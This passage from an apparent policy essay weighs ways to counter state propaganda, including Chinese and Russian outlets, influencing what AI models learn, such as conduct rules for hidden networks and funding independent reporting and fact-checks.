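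Rules on conduct are the fairest of these proposals in one respect, because they would apply equally to a hidden network that supports Ukraine and one that supports Russia. Their main weakness is that Chinese state media can obey every such rule by publishing openly under their own names, and still influence what models learn.

Funding reliable reporting would help with that problem, especially in languages where state outlets supply much of the text. Alyukov and colleagues' proposal to fill data voids has the same aim. Even a few good fact-checks might make a large difference, as long as publishers let AI systems read them.

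Whoever pays would still influence which subjects get attention, and a newspaper that depends on a foreign government's grants may look like propaganda to its readers. Several funders and an independent editor would reduce that risk. Better reporting could show who hit a monastery or whether a famous musician criticised a prime minister. It would do much less to settle the dispute over Crimea, where both sides already know who controls the territory.
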